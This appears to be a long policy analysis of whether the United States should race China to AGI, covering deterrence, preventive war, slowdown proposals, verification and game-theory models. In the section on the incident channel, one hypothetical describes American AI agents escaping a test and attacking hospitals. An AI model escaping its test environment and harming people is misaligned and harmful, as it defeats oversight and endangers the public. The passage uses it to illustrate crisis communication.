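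Fearon argues in the RAND volume that AGI will not overturn nuclear deterrence. To do so, it would have to enable either a first strike that destroys nearly all of a rival's weapons or a nearly perfect defence against the ones that remain. A first strike requires thousands of steps to go right, and nobody can rehearse it under real conditions. If an attacker has to destroy 200 launchers, for example, and has an independent 99% chance with each, its chance of destroying them all is only 13%, and a single surviving launcher could destroy a city.

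The other side can also make the attack harder. It can add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, or keep its submarines in a lake, where enemy ships can't reach them. Against a perfect missile defence, it could smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's country. Fearon cites North Korea, whose economy is tiny next to America's but whose modest arsenal makes it quite secure against invasion. If Fearon is right, a country that loses the AI race has less reason to start a war, though the winner also gains less.

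Fearon still sees dangers in this world. Nuclear powers in a serious dispute compete in their willingness to risk escalation, which he compares to bidding in an auction. Even if AI didn't make a first strike possible, it could cause trouble because a state worried about its missiles would take precautions. Hiding nuclear devices in foreign cities might restore deterrence, but an accident with one, or its discovery, could start the war they were meant to prevent.

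Shorter warning times are a further danger. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, so leaders may have only minutes to decide whether an attack is real. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack would probably have involved many more. AI that compared data from more sensors might catch such an error sooner. But if a country feared that AI had made its missiles easy to find, it might plan to launch them at the first warning, and an officer like Petrov would have less time to judge whether the warning was false.

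### Facts, beliefs and speed

In reply to arguments like Fearon's, Mueller says that leaders act on what they believe. If Chinese leaders thought that American AI was about to make their missiles useless, they might attack even if it never could. He cites Japan, whose leaders started a disastrous war in 1941 out of strategic desperation. He advises the country in the lead not to oversell what AGI will do, but admits that AI companies have strong incentives to oversell it, because large promises attract investors.

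Beliefs can also prevent a war. Mueller notes that China may have no interest in attacking, because it may expect to copy American advances and use them better. Its leaders may also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company. Mueller concludes from the past 80 years that deterrence usually works, since states are often hostile to each other but rarely go to war. Fearon and Mueller can both be right, and if they are, one of the easiest ways to make war less likely is to convince Beijing that its submarines are safe.

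Sarah Kreps disagrees with most critics of racing about speed. Her chapter argues that a faster race would shorten the most dangerous period, the time before AGI, when each state knows something powerful is coming but cannot tell how far its rivals have got. Such uncertainty helped cause the repeated crises between the United States and the Soviet Union from 1945 to 1962. Once AGI arrives, it might help both sides predict how a crisis would develop and understand each other's warnings. Kreps assumes governments can follow each other's progress, for instance through published test results and the amount of computing power in use.

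Whether racing lowers the total risk of war depends on how much it raises the risk in each year. Suppose, using invented numbers, that without racing the uncertain period lasts ten years and the chance of war is 0.5% a year, for a total risk of about 4.9%. If racing cuts the period to four years and doubles the annual risk to 1%, the total falls to 3.9%. If it raises the annual risk to 2%, the total is 7.8%. The totals with and without racing are equal when racing raises the annual risk to about 1.25%. The weakest part of the argument is its assumption that the danger ends when AGI arrives. According to Burdette and Demelash, the temptation to attack is greater once one side has a monopoly.

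Racing also tends to make AI development less open. Kreps acknowledges that a state that reveals its progress may lose out to one that conceals its own. In the same volume, Miles Brundage argues that the pace of competition makes an international crisis likely. Kreps puts full AGI 15 to 30 years away, whereas Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every valuable task done on a computer better and more cheaply than people. If AGI is only a year or two away, the uncertain period will be short whether or not anyone races, so shortening it would gain little.

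### What history suggests

States have attacked foreign nuclear programmes several times. After bombing Iraq's Osirak reactor, Israel bombed a reactor in Syria in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. None of the countries attacked had nuclear weapons. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme before China's first test in 1964, but decided against it.

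In a 2010 study of attacks on nuclear programmes between 1941 and 2000, Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps found that states were more likely to attack a programme, or seriously consider it, if they had fought the other country before, if their foreign policies differed widely, or if the other country was highly autocratic. The first two conditions hold whether the United States or China is the attacker. The third holds only for an American attack on China, which is another reason not to assume that China would be the attacker.

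These attacks often caused shorter delays than the attackers hoped. After the attack on Osirak, Iraq began a secret weapons programme. Around 2010, the Stuxnet computer worm wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, but Iran replaced them. An AI project might recover even faster if copies of its model survived, though a data centre full of advanced chips would take a long time to rebuild.

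Past power shifts offer only limited evidence about the risk of war. In *Destined for War* (2017), the political scientist Graham Allison counted 16 cases over 500 years in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and 12 ended in war. But the sample is small, and other scholars dispute which cases belong in it. Both cases since 1945 ended peacefully, including the Cold War, which is the closest to the present rivalry because both sides had nuclear weapons.

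The nuclear cases are a good guide to how states behave when a rival is building something frightening and can't yet hit back, but China already can. Its AI industry is also harder to destroy than a single reactor, and its progress is harder to measure from outside. These differences make a large open attack less likely than the nuclear cases suggest. Secret sabotage may be more likely, since it costs little and the victim may never find out who did it. The Cold War is a better guide to a full-scale war, but only as long as AI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, which is disputed.

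Nobody can forecast such a war with much confidence. Fearon uses a US–China war in 2028 as an example of something that even AGI could not predict, because it would depend on too many events that no one can observe.

### How much of the risk comes from racing

The United States and China could go to war over Taiwan even without AI. They could also go to war over AI without a race, because a cautious American project might still frighten Beijing if it seemed likely to succeed. RAND researchers wrote in another paper that the risk of conflict could rise if either country achieves AGI, though AGI could also give both countries reasons to cooperate. The table divides up a hypothetical ten-year risk of war.

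| Main cause of the war | Without racing | With racing |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan and other disputes | 5% | 5% |
| Fear of the other side's future AI | 1% | 2% |
| A crisis that military AI makes worse | 1% | 1.5% |
| Total | 7% | 8.5% |

On these figures, racing adds 1.5 percentage points to a risk that comes mostly from Taiwan and other disputes.

However, the causes partly overlap. Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced chips, so a Chinese government that was falling behind might see an invasion or blockade as a way to slow American AI. Fearon mentions that AI-assisted targeting could help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. Mueller adds that in a war over the island, either side might strike the other's AI industry, even if AI had no part in causing the war. If racing made Beijing more likely to move against Taiwan, the figure in the first row of the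 table would rise too. That figure is the largest, so even a small proportional rise would matter.

A state's fear of a rival's future AI depends mainly on how large it expects the rival's lead to become and how quickly, and much less on how the rival got the lead. Chip controls that put China a further six months behind could frighten Beijing more than an American laboratory that gained two months by skipping safety tests. A policy can therefore carry a much lower risk of misalignment than racing but a higher risk of preventive war.

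Racing itself gives China less time to protect its submarines and diplomats less time to agree on limits. A government that says it must win whatever the consequences also makes its promises of restraint harder to believe. Governments can reduce some of the danger without settling how fast to go. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making the American AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack and preparing defences against a rival's new weapons. These measures would make an attack less tempting because it would achieve less, whether or not the target country is racing.

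## How a rival responds, and the alternatives to racing

A government that decides against racing still has to choose another policy. Four alternatives come up most often:

- Giving up the contest. American developers stop building more capable models, while China continues and the United States does nothing to slow it.
- Slowing down within the lead. American developers advance more slowly and use the time for safety work, but they never give up more time than they are ahead.
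- Slowing the rival. The United States restricts China's supply of chips, while American developers keep all their precautions and do not speed up.
- A verified agreement. Both countries limit how fast their AI advances, and each can check that the other complies.

A government can combine some of these approaches. Amodei, for example, wants American companies to slow down without giving up their lead, the US government to keep its chip controls, and both to work towards an agreement with China.

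### How the alternatives compare with racing

The table lists invented probabilities for each policy. The last column is the expected loss, as a share of a good future's value, if the severities are 0.8 for lock-in, 1 for loss of control and 0.2 for war. For racing, it is 0.8 × 5% + 1 × 12% + 0.2 × 8.5% = 17.7%.

| | Lock-in | Loss of control | War | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 5% | 12% | 8.5% | 17.7% |
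| Giving up | 20% | 10% | 7% | 27.4% |
| Slowing down within the lead | 6% | 9% | 7.5% | 15.3% |
| Slowing the rival | 4% | 10% | 9% | 15.0% |
| Verified agreement | 5% | 6% | 6% | 11.2% |

On these numbers, racing is much better than giving up but worse than every other option, so two writers who agree on every probability can still reach opposite conclusions if they compare racing with different alternatives.

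Giving up the race would greatly increase the risk of lock-in because China would almost certainly be first. It would reduce the risk of losing control of AI only a little, since China would still build it, though perhaps in less of a hurry. Beijing would no longer fear an American AGI, but Washington might fear a Chinese one enough to attack.

Slowing down within the lead gives developers more time for safety. The main danger is that nobody knows exactly how long the lead is, and estimates run from about two months to eight. If the United States believed it was eight months ahead and gave up six months, but was actually two months ahead, it would end up four months behind. The table assumes that slowing down would raise the risk of lock-in to 6%. If it would raise the risk above 9%, racing would be the better choice, given the table's other figures.

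Chip controls lengthen the American lead without requiring American developers to cut safety work. They carry the highest risk of war of any option in the table because a wider gap may frighten China's leaders. A verified agreement reduces the risk of losing control of AI the most, since both countries slow down, and it keeps China behind as long as neither country cheats. It also delays the benefits of AI, and the table doesn't include that delay.

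The United States can adopt any of these policies alone except the agreement, which also needs China's consent. But failed talks might do little harm. If negotiations had a 50% chance of success and the United States raced after a failure, the expected loss would be about 14.5%, less than from racing immediately. This estimate assumes the United States loses none of its lead while it negotiates.

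### Whether China would race anyway

Many defenders of racing assume that China will race no matter what the United States does. If they are right, an agreement is impossible, but the United States could still slow down as long as it stayed ahead, or restrict chips, because neither policy depends on China holding back.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, found little evidence in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the Chinese government was racing to build AGI. Chinese policy concentrated on using AI throughout the economy, and much of the talk of a US–China race came from Americans. Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that this talk could help create a real race.

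China's main AI plan, "AI Plus" of August 2025, fits that account. It aims for more than 70% adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027 and sets no date for AGI. Some Chinese companies are more ambitious. Alibaba's chief executive said in September 2025 that the company was working towards superintelligence. It had promised to invest 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) over three years, less than the about $80 billion Microsoft had planned to spend on AI data centres in a single year.

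The chip trade in 2026 suggests that Beijing is in less of a hurry than its companies. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described "a paucity of orders" for the H200 chips that Washington lets China buy, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He attributed this to China trying to build up its own chip industry. A government that expected the next two years to settle the world's future would probably buy every chip it could get.

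Chinese laboratories work hard to keep up. Anthropic found that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models, which they could use to train their own. Copying the leader keeps a laboratory close behind but can't by itself put it in front. The evidence therefore fits a country determined not to fall far behind better than one rushing to reach AGI first. China could still start racing if it came to believe that being first was decisive.

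### How American racing could speed up China

The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, give two reasons to expect American racing to make China go faster. The first is the security dilemma, in which measures that one country considers defensive look threatening to another, which responds in kind. Chinese officials can read that Vice President JD Vance fears Americans could end up "enslaved" to Chinese AI, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has said "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

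The other reason is that knowledge leaks. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first model that reasoned at length before it answered. The company kept its methods secret, but the release showed that the approach worked. DeepSeek released a similar model, R1, four months later.

Suppose China always copies an American advance after four months. If racing lets American laboratories make each advance two months sooner, China also gets it two months sooner. The American lead is still four months, and both countries have two months less to prepare.

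The same mechanism could make American restraint more useful, because Chinese laboratories would have less to copy. But they would keep going after they caught up with the American frontier. They would then have to make more of the discoveries themselves, which they may be quite able to do.

Some leads do last for decades, and Arbel and Tokson give stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips as examples. Those leads depend on factories, enormous investments and skills that are hard to write down. America's advantage in computing power depends on the same chip-printing machines, so it will probably last longer than an advantage in algorithms. This is a reason to protect a lead with chip controls instead of by moving faster.

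### The slowdown debate of 2026

Amodei's September essay brought these alternatives into public debate. The first of his three steps is for every leading AI company to give outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access its employees have. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments and report incidents, much as government supervisors work inside some banks. Anthropic promised to give this access whether or not anyone else did.

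In the second step, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast AI advances. They would need their governments' help, because competition law may forbid some of these agreements. In the third step, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, if they can find a way to check compliance.

Amodei's November essay proposes legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the whole frontier. The government could block risky training, and a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. A 90-day wait should delay progress by less than that, because people and older models could keep working in the meantime.

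The leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX's AI division supported the September call. The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) assesses the commitments some of them made. President Trump did not support the call, answering that whoever wins AI wins. Leavy agrees with that claim and argues that there are two ways to win, by reaching superintelligence first or by making the open model that everyone else builds on, and that Amodei's plan threatens both. China already leads in open models, and users downloaded Alibaba's Qwen three billion times in six months.

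Popular open models could give China a good deal of commercial and political influence. But they are a weaker reason to reject limits on frontier development than Leavy's argument about superintelligence, because a country can release excellent open models without advancing its strongest ones at full speed. Leavy's argument applies mainly if slowing down would use up the whole lead, which Amodei says must not happen.

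Trump's own policy relies on companies to regulate themselves. In late September, he and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Because the accord is voluntary, it can do little to stop a company from going faster than the rest.

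David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the November proposals "regulatory capture", according to Axios, meaning that Anthropic was trying to shape the rules to suit itself. Anthropic could gain from rules that were expensive for smaller competitors. But a rule that helps Anthropic may also make AI safer, so the objection is mainly a reason for someone other than Anthropic to write the details. Congress may be more receptive to the proposals in January, when Democrats take control of both houses. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, notes that Democratic leaders have called for a bill, though the White House may still resist one.

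In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (2026), Leicht and Singer, researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, set out what pacing would require. They say the industry must first define a suitable pace, which could limit what models can do, how much computing power goes into developing new ones, or both. Next it needs a way to check compliance. Then the government has to remove legal barriers, bind companies that refuse to take part, and eventually extend the rules abroad. Leicht thinks almost as much risk remains if a single major developer refuses.

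By that standard, the United States has barely started. Companies have not agreed on what to limit, and Leicht thought in September that Congress was unlikely to act in time.

### Beijing's reply and the talks

Beijing rejected the September proposal within days. The foreign ministry called it "fearmongering", and the commerce ministry called the essay proof that America was pursuing "technological hegemony". Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, also quotes Chinese researchers. Xiang Ligang, a technology policy commentator, objected that Amodei admits pacing will eventually need China's cooperation, yet wants to restrict China's chips and widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models.

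Xiang has a point, because the same essay that expressed hope for coordination with China also said Washington should "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China". But a first public reply to an American executive is weak evidence of what Beijing would accept from an American president. Singer expects that Beijing's position may change as Chinese companies find dangerous behaviour in their own models.

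During President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). Xi said AI must develop under human control. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. When they met again in Shenzhen in November, the two presidents agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI.

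An incident channel could prevent a war. For example, if a swarm of American agents escaped from a test and attacked Chinese hospitals, Washington could tell Beijing that it had not ordered the attack. But the governments have not said who will staff the channel or what should happen after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports. They also have not explained how the rule on military decisions will work.

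Neither country has promised to slow down, but their talks include exchanges about how to test advanced models before release. These could help later, because the countries can't agree to hold back dangerous models until they agree on how to recognise them.

### Chip controls as protection and as an obstacle

Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chip-making tools the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap with the United States. If so, the United States can protect its lead by restricting that access, without speeding up its own AI development.

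Controls could also help Washington negotiate. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (August 2026) argues that a longer lead would give the United States more leverage and more time to manage the risks. It also recommends developing technology that would let countries verify an agreement without trusting each other. Washington might, for instance, offer to sell chips for data centres that inspectors could visit.

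But chip controls also give China reasons to refuse an agreement to slow down. If the agreement held both countries to the same speed, China would stay behind for as long as it lasted. From Beijing's point of view, the United States would have used the controls to get ahead and then asked everyone to slow down. China would need something in return, most obviously chips. The more chips the United States sold, the less protection it would have if the agreement failed.

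Controls also encourage China to make its own chips, and the leverage they provide will shrink as it succeeds. They make cheating harder to detect, too. Nvidia can tell inspectors how many chips it has sold to a Chinese company, but only China would have full records of what Chinese factories made, and smuggled chips are missing from official records. But controls also leave China with fewer chips in total, which limits the size of a secret project and delays any benefit from cheating.

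### What inspectors would have to detect

A cheating country could train a model larger than the agreement allowed, or use AI to automate research that the agreement restricted. It could do this in a secret data centre, or in a declared one while claiming that the chips were serving ordinary customers. Inspectors would therefore need to know roughly how many advanced chips each country had, where they were and what they were being used for.

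Some verification is possible without the other side's permission. Satellites can photograph large data centres and measure their heat, and spies or defectors can report secret ones. Other methods need cooperation, such as visits to count chips, or devices that record how much data passes between them. Training a large model usually requires many chips to exchange data constantly, whereas answering customers' questions requires much less exchange. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) similarly divides the methods into unilateral and bilateral ones. Singer warns that the science of verification is still young, and that nobody knows exactly what is technically possible.

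Evaluators inside American companies would solve only part of this problem. They could show the US government and rival American companies that a laboratory was keeping its promises. But the Chinese government would have little reason to believe a report from METR unless its own experts could check it, and American companies would be reluctant to admit Chinese inspectors who might steal their methods.

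Verification does not have to be perfect, because a country that cheats needs time to catch up. Suppose an agreement limits both countries to half the speed at which China could otherwise advance, but China secretly advances at three-quarters of its full speed. Each month, it gains a quarter of a month of full-speed progress on the United States. If inspectors have a 5% chance of catching China in any given month, its chance of overtaking the United States undetected depends heavily on the size of the US lead, which the table measures in months of full-speed Chinese progress.

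| American lead | Time China needs to catch up | Chance that it does so undetected |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 12 months | 54% |
| 6 months | 24 months | 29% |
| 12 months | 48 months | 9% |

A larger lead gives inspectors more time to find the cheating and the United States more time to respond. If the inspectors found it after a year, a United States that started six months ahead would still be three months ahead and could return to full speed.

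The secret project would also have to be large. Parrack's estimates imply that research speed rises roughly with the square root of computing power. China would then need about 25% of its computing power to advance at half speed and about 56% to advance at three-quarters speed. To advance at three-quarters speed while appearing to advance at half speed, it would have to hide the difference, almost a third of its total computing power. If it hid only 5%, it would take more than ten years to make up a six-month lead.

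These figures are too optimistic if AI can greatly accelerate its own development, because a small secret project might then speed up. A few researchers could also discover a much more efficient way to train models, using too few chips for inspectors to notice. A spy who stole the weights of the best American model could wipe out the lead in a day, so an agreement would depend on good security as well as inspections.

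If the United States cheated on an agreement, its existing lead over China would grow every month, and China would have no lead of its own to protect it while inspectors searched for violations. A larger American lead therefore makes an agreement safer for the United States but riskier for China, which would probably demand stricter inspections of American laboratories than the United States would need of Chinese ones.

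## Published models of the tradeoff

Since 2024, several researchers have tried to model the whole choice between racing and restraint. Some estimate how good and how likely each outcome is, then compare the totals for racing and restraint. Others use game theory to work out what each country would do given what it expects from its rival.

### A simulation that narrowly favours racing

niplav (2024), in *An AI Race With China Can Be Better Than Not Racing*, ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws each uncertain quantity at random from a range of plausible values, repeats this many thousands of times and averages the results. The United States either races China to transformative AI, which for this purpose is much the same as AGI, or drops out and lets China build it alone. Extinction is worth 0, and a future in which an international project builds the technology without hurry is worth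 1 on average.

The table gives the average inputs. The last column multiplies the chance of avoiding a catastrophe by the value of the future that follows.

| | Chance of catastrophe | Value if there is none | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| US wins a race | 10% | 0.95 | 0.855 |
| China wins a race | 20% | 0.80 | 0.640 |
| China builds alone | 15% | 0.85 | 0.722 |
| International project | 2% | 1.00 | 0.980 |

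The United States wins about 53% of the simulated races, so racing is worth 0.53 × 0.855 + 0.47 × 0.640 = 0.754, compared with 0.722 for dropping out. niplav had expected dropping out to be worth more.

The value of 0.80 for a Chinese victory is higher than most advocates of racing would give. niplav gives a 35% chance that the people who control American AI would ignore the public and take power for themselves, and doubts that the winner's nationality matters much in the very long run. niplav assigns China a higher risk of catastrophe in a race because the alignment problem has attracted less attention there. Without a race, China would be in less of a hurry, so its risk falls by five percentage points.

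### How little it takes to reverse the result

The 53% figure is too low for a country with a real lead. niplav assumed that China was about a year behind, but the simulation draws the two countries' dates independently from ranges that span decades. In one run, the United States might build transformative AI in 2060 and China in 2036. If China arrived a year after the United States, give or take a year, the United States would win about 84% of the time and racing would score about 0.82. niplav later made China's date depend on the American one and reported almost no change, so the dependence was presumably weak.

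Small changes to other inputs erase the advantage of racing:

- The risk when the United States wins rises from 10% to about 16%. This is only one standard deviation in the distribution that niplav chose for it.
- The risk when China builds alone falls from 15% to about 11%.
- Racing has an extra 4% chance of ending in something worthless, such as a ruinous war. The simulation leaves out war altogether.

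A larger problem is that the simulation compares racing with giving up, the weakest alternative. Suppose the United States would win 88% of the time without racing and 93% with it, as in the earlier illustration of a seven-month lead. On the simulation's other averages, racing scores 0.93 × 0.855 + 0.07 × 0.640 = 0.840. If the United States instead kept its precautions and its risk was 8% rather than 10%, it would score 0.88 × 0.92 × 0.95 + 0.12 × 0.640 = 0.846. With these numbers, racing is the worse choice if it adds more than about 1.3 percentage points to the American risk.

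niplav also considered campaigning for an international project, and concluded that this is better than racing if it has at least a 20% chance of success. But the simulation tried only 10% and 20%. The break-even point is (0.754 − 0.722) / (0.980 − 0.722), or about 12%. Even that figure assumes that the United States drops out if the campaign fails. If it raced instead, a campaign with a 10% chance of success would score 0.1 × 0.980 + 0.9 × 0.754 = 0.777, which is better than racing from the start, as long as the talks cost none of the American lead. The score leaves out delay, though. The international project would take about 20 years longer than a racing United States, which matters a good deal to people who hope AI will cure their diseases.

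Michael Dickens, who had built a similar model a few weeks earlier, objected that China would not be certain to win if the United States held back, because China might slow down in response. Dickens also argued that racing is so bad for safety that an unhurried China would probably be less dangerous than a racing United States, but called this debatable. If both countries had a 10% risk, China building alone would score 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.765 and racing would score lower.

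In Dickens's own model, racing was the worse choice, and getting the opposite result required contorting the inputs. Dickens had not yet published the model and warned that it might contain unfair assumptions.

niplav replied that the simulation's risks were meant to represent a typical reader's views. niplav's own estimate of the risk was about 60%, mostly from races, and about 45% without a race. If the 60% applies whoever wins, racing scores about 0.35 and dropping out about 0.47. The author of the best-known calculation in favour of racing therefore held beliefs that, in the same calculation, count against it.

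### The RAND game

Another reader complained that the simulation left out strategy. If both countries would prefer to go slowly, each one's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, model this with two identical countries. Each chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects precautions, without knowing the other's choice. One of them then gets AGI first. The model has four quantities:

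- *A* is the payoff to the country that gets AGI first.
- *B* is the payoff to the other country, which can still adopt the technology later. It is smaller than *A*.
- *x* is the chance that a country at the baseline pace comes first if its rival accelerates. It is below 0.5. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance.
- *c* is the cost to each country if either accelerates. It covers misaligned AGI, misuse and war.

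Suppose the rival holds back. A country that also holds back expects 0.5*A* + 0.5*B*. If it accelerates, it expects (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c*. Subtracting one from the other gives

> gain from accelerating alone = (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*.

Here 0.5 − *x* is the extra chance of coming first, and *A* − *B* is what coming first is worth.

Now suppose the rival accelerates. Holding back gives *xA* + (1 − *x*)*B* − *c*, and accelerating gives 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* − *c*, so

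> gain from matching the rival = (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*).

The loss *c* cancels out because the country bears it whether or not it races. Since *x* is below 0.5 and *A* is larger than *B*, the country always does better by racing if its rival races.

For example, let *A* be 100, *B* be 20 and *x* be 0.25. The extra chance of coming first is then worth 0.25 × (100 − 20) = 20. The table shows one country's payoffs when the shared cost is below 20, at 10, and when it is above 20, at 30.

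| | Rival holds back | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back, cost 10 | 60 | 30 |
| Accelerate, cost 10 | 70 | 50 |
| Hold back, cost 30 | 60 | 10 |
| Accelerate, cost 30 | 50 | 30 |

When the cost is 10, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Both accelerate and get 50, although both could have had 60.

When the cost is 30, a country does best to do whatever its rival does. This is a coordination game, in which mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both stable. Holding back gains 10 if the rival also holds back and loses 20 if it doesn't, so it is worthwhile only if the probability that the rival holds back is more than two-thirds. In general, this threshold is (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) / *c*. If the cost were 200, it would be 10%.

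Whether the United States and China are in a prisoner's dilemma therefore depends partly on what their leaders believe. Abraham and colleagues assume both countries see the same costs and benefits. If Beijing put the cost at 30 and Washington put it at 10, Washington would accelerate and Beijing would follow.

### Repeated choices

Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose in each round whether to accelerate or hold back, earning returns from ordinary AI until AGI arrives. Even in a prisoner's dilemma, both countries can keep holding back if each expects the other to respond to a single violation by accelerating in every later round.

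The example with a cost of 10 can be extended so that each country earns 5 a round when both hold back, 3 when both accelerate and 8 when it accelerates alone. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, keeping the agreement is worth 105 and breaking it 83.5. If the chance is 50%, keeping it is worth 65 and breaking it 65.5. The threat of future punishment matters less when AGI may arrive soon, so an agreement is easier to sustain if countries make it early. The threat also works only if each country can detect a violation.

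Repeated play does not help in every model. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, starts with a game in which cooperation produces the most economic growth but each country does best by sabotaging the other. Adding "wonder weapons", repeated play and pre-emptive strikes makes the competition worse. Cooperation becomes possible only once Root adds existential risks that accumulate over time.

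### If a second racer adds risk

The claim that racing is always the better response to a racing rival depends on the assumption that two racing countries are no more dangerous than one. Abraham and colleagues list this assumption as a limitation. It is a serious one because a second racer adds another group of hurried engineers who could lose control of their AI, and it puts more pressure on the country already racing.

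If a second racer adds a cost *d*, the gain from matching becomes (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *d*. In the example, matching leaves a country worse off if *d* is above 20. If *d* and the original cost are both 30, a country whose rival accelerates gets 10 by holding back and 0 by accelerating. Holding back is then better whatever the rival does.

When the original cost is 10, each country wants to do the opposite of the other. It gets 70 by accelerating against a cautious rival, but if the rival accelerates, it gets 30 by holding back and only 20 by accelerating too. Game theorists call this chicken, after the contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Abraham and colleagues consider chicken unrealistic for AGI because in their model it would require odd assumptions, such as a slower country being more likely to win. The risk added by a second racer can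 produce chicken without such assumptions. Chicken is also dangerous because each country may try to look reckless so that the other gives in.

The model also understates the value of restraint by assuming that if one country accelerates, both bear the full cost, even if the careful country gets AGI first. This assumption makes sense if the cost is a war provoked by the race, but less so if it comes from misaligned AGI, because a careful winner should be safer. If the cost arises only when an accelerating country wins, a careful country avoids it with probability *x*. In the example, holding back against a racing rival is then better once the cost exceeds 80.

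### What payoff tables can prove

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue against racing by starting with the prisoner's dilemma and lowering two of its payoffs in stages. The table gives one country's payoffs at each stage.

| | Usual case for racing | After counting the dangers | After doubting a decisive advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race alone | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
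| Hold back alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These numbers are ordinal (only their order counts). In the first two columns, the order is enough to show that racing is better whatever the rival does. In the last column, racing alone is no better than mutual restraint, so a country that is sure its rival will hold back has no reason to race.

The last column still leaves opponents of racing with a problem, because racing is as good as holding back if the rival is cautious and better if the rival races. So a country that cannot affect its rival's choice, and sees even a small chance that the rival will race, should race too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum avoid this conclusion by arguing that restraint makes the rival less likely to race. They take no position on what to do if the rival is certain to race regardless.

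Ordinal payoffs can't show how much the United States must influence China for holding back to be the better choice. If, for illustration, the last column gives real quantities and China is 90% likely to race if the United States does, the expected payoff from racing is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2. Holding back is better only if it cuts the chance that China races to below 60%. Changing the payoff for holding back alone from 0 to 0.9 preserves the ranking but raises that threshold to about 86%. The table is therefore consistent with both the view that American restraint must transform Chinese policy and the view that a slight effect is enough.

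The ranking of outcomes may also be wrong. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention that extinction could be much worse than a rival's decisive advantage, but set this aside. If the risk of extinction made a mutual race worse than holding back alone, the best response to a racing rival would be to hold back.

### When to pause while a rival races

In some models, a country can never gain by pausing. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a country's security as its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's, and concludes from this that competition forces both countries to neglect safety. But the formula has no term for catastrophe, so a pause can only lower a country's score.

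*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) includes a model in which two countries compete to build superintelligence, and each either races or pauses. A safe win is worth 1 and a catastrophe is worth −*C*. When the winner takes everything, a safe loss is worth 0. The risk of catastrophe is 15% if the winner raced and zero if it paused.

Suppose the countries are equally capable and fairly sure what building superintelligence requires. If both pause, each has a 50% chance of a safe win, worth 0.5. Racing against a pausing rival raises a country's chance of winning to 82% and is worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*). Racing and pausing are worth the same when *C* is about 1.6. The table gives this threshold and the higher one at which a country should pause even if its rival races, both calculated from Roussel and colleagues' formulas.

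| | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Fairly sure what is required | *C* above 1.6 | *C* above 8.9 |
| Less sure | *C* above 0.8 | *C* above 2.2 |

Uncertainty about what it takes to win favours restraint because it reduces what a country gains by racing. In the second row, racing against a pausing rival raises the chance of winning only to 68%.

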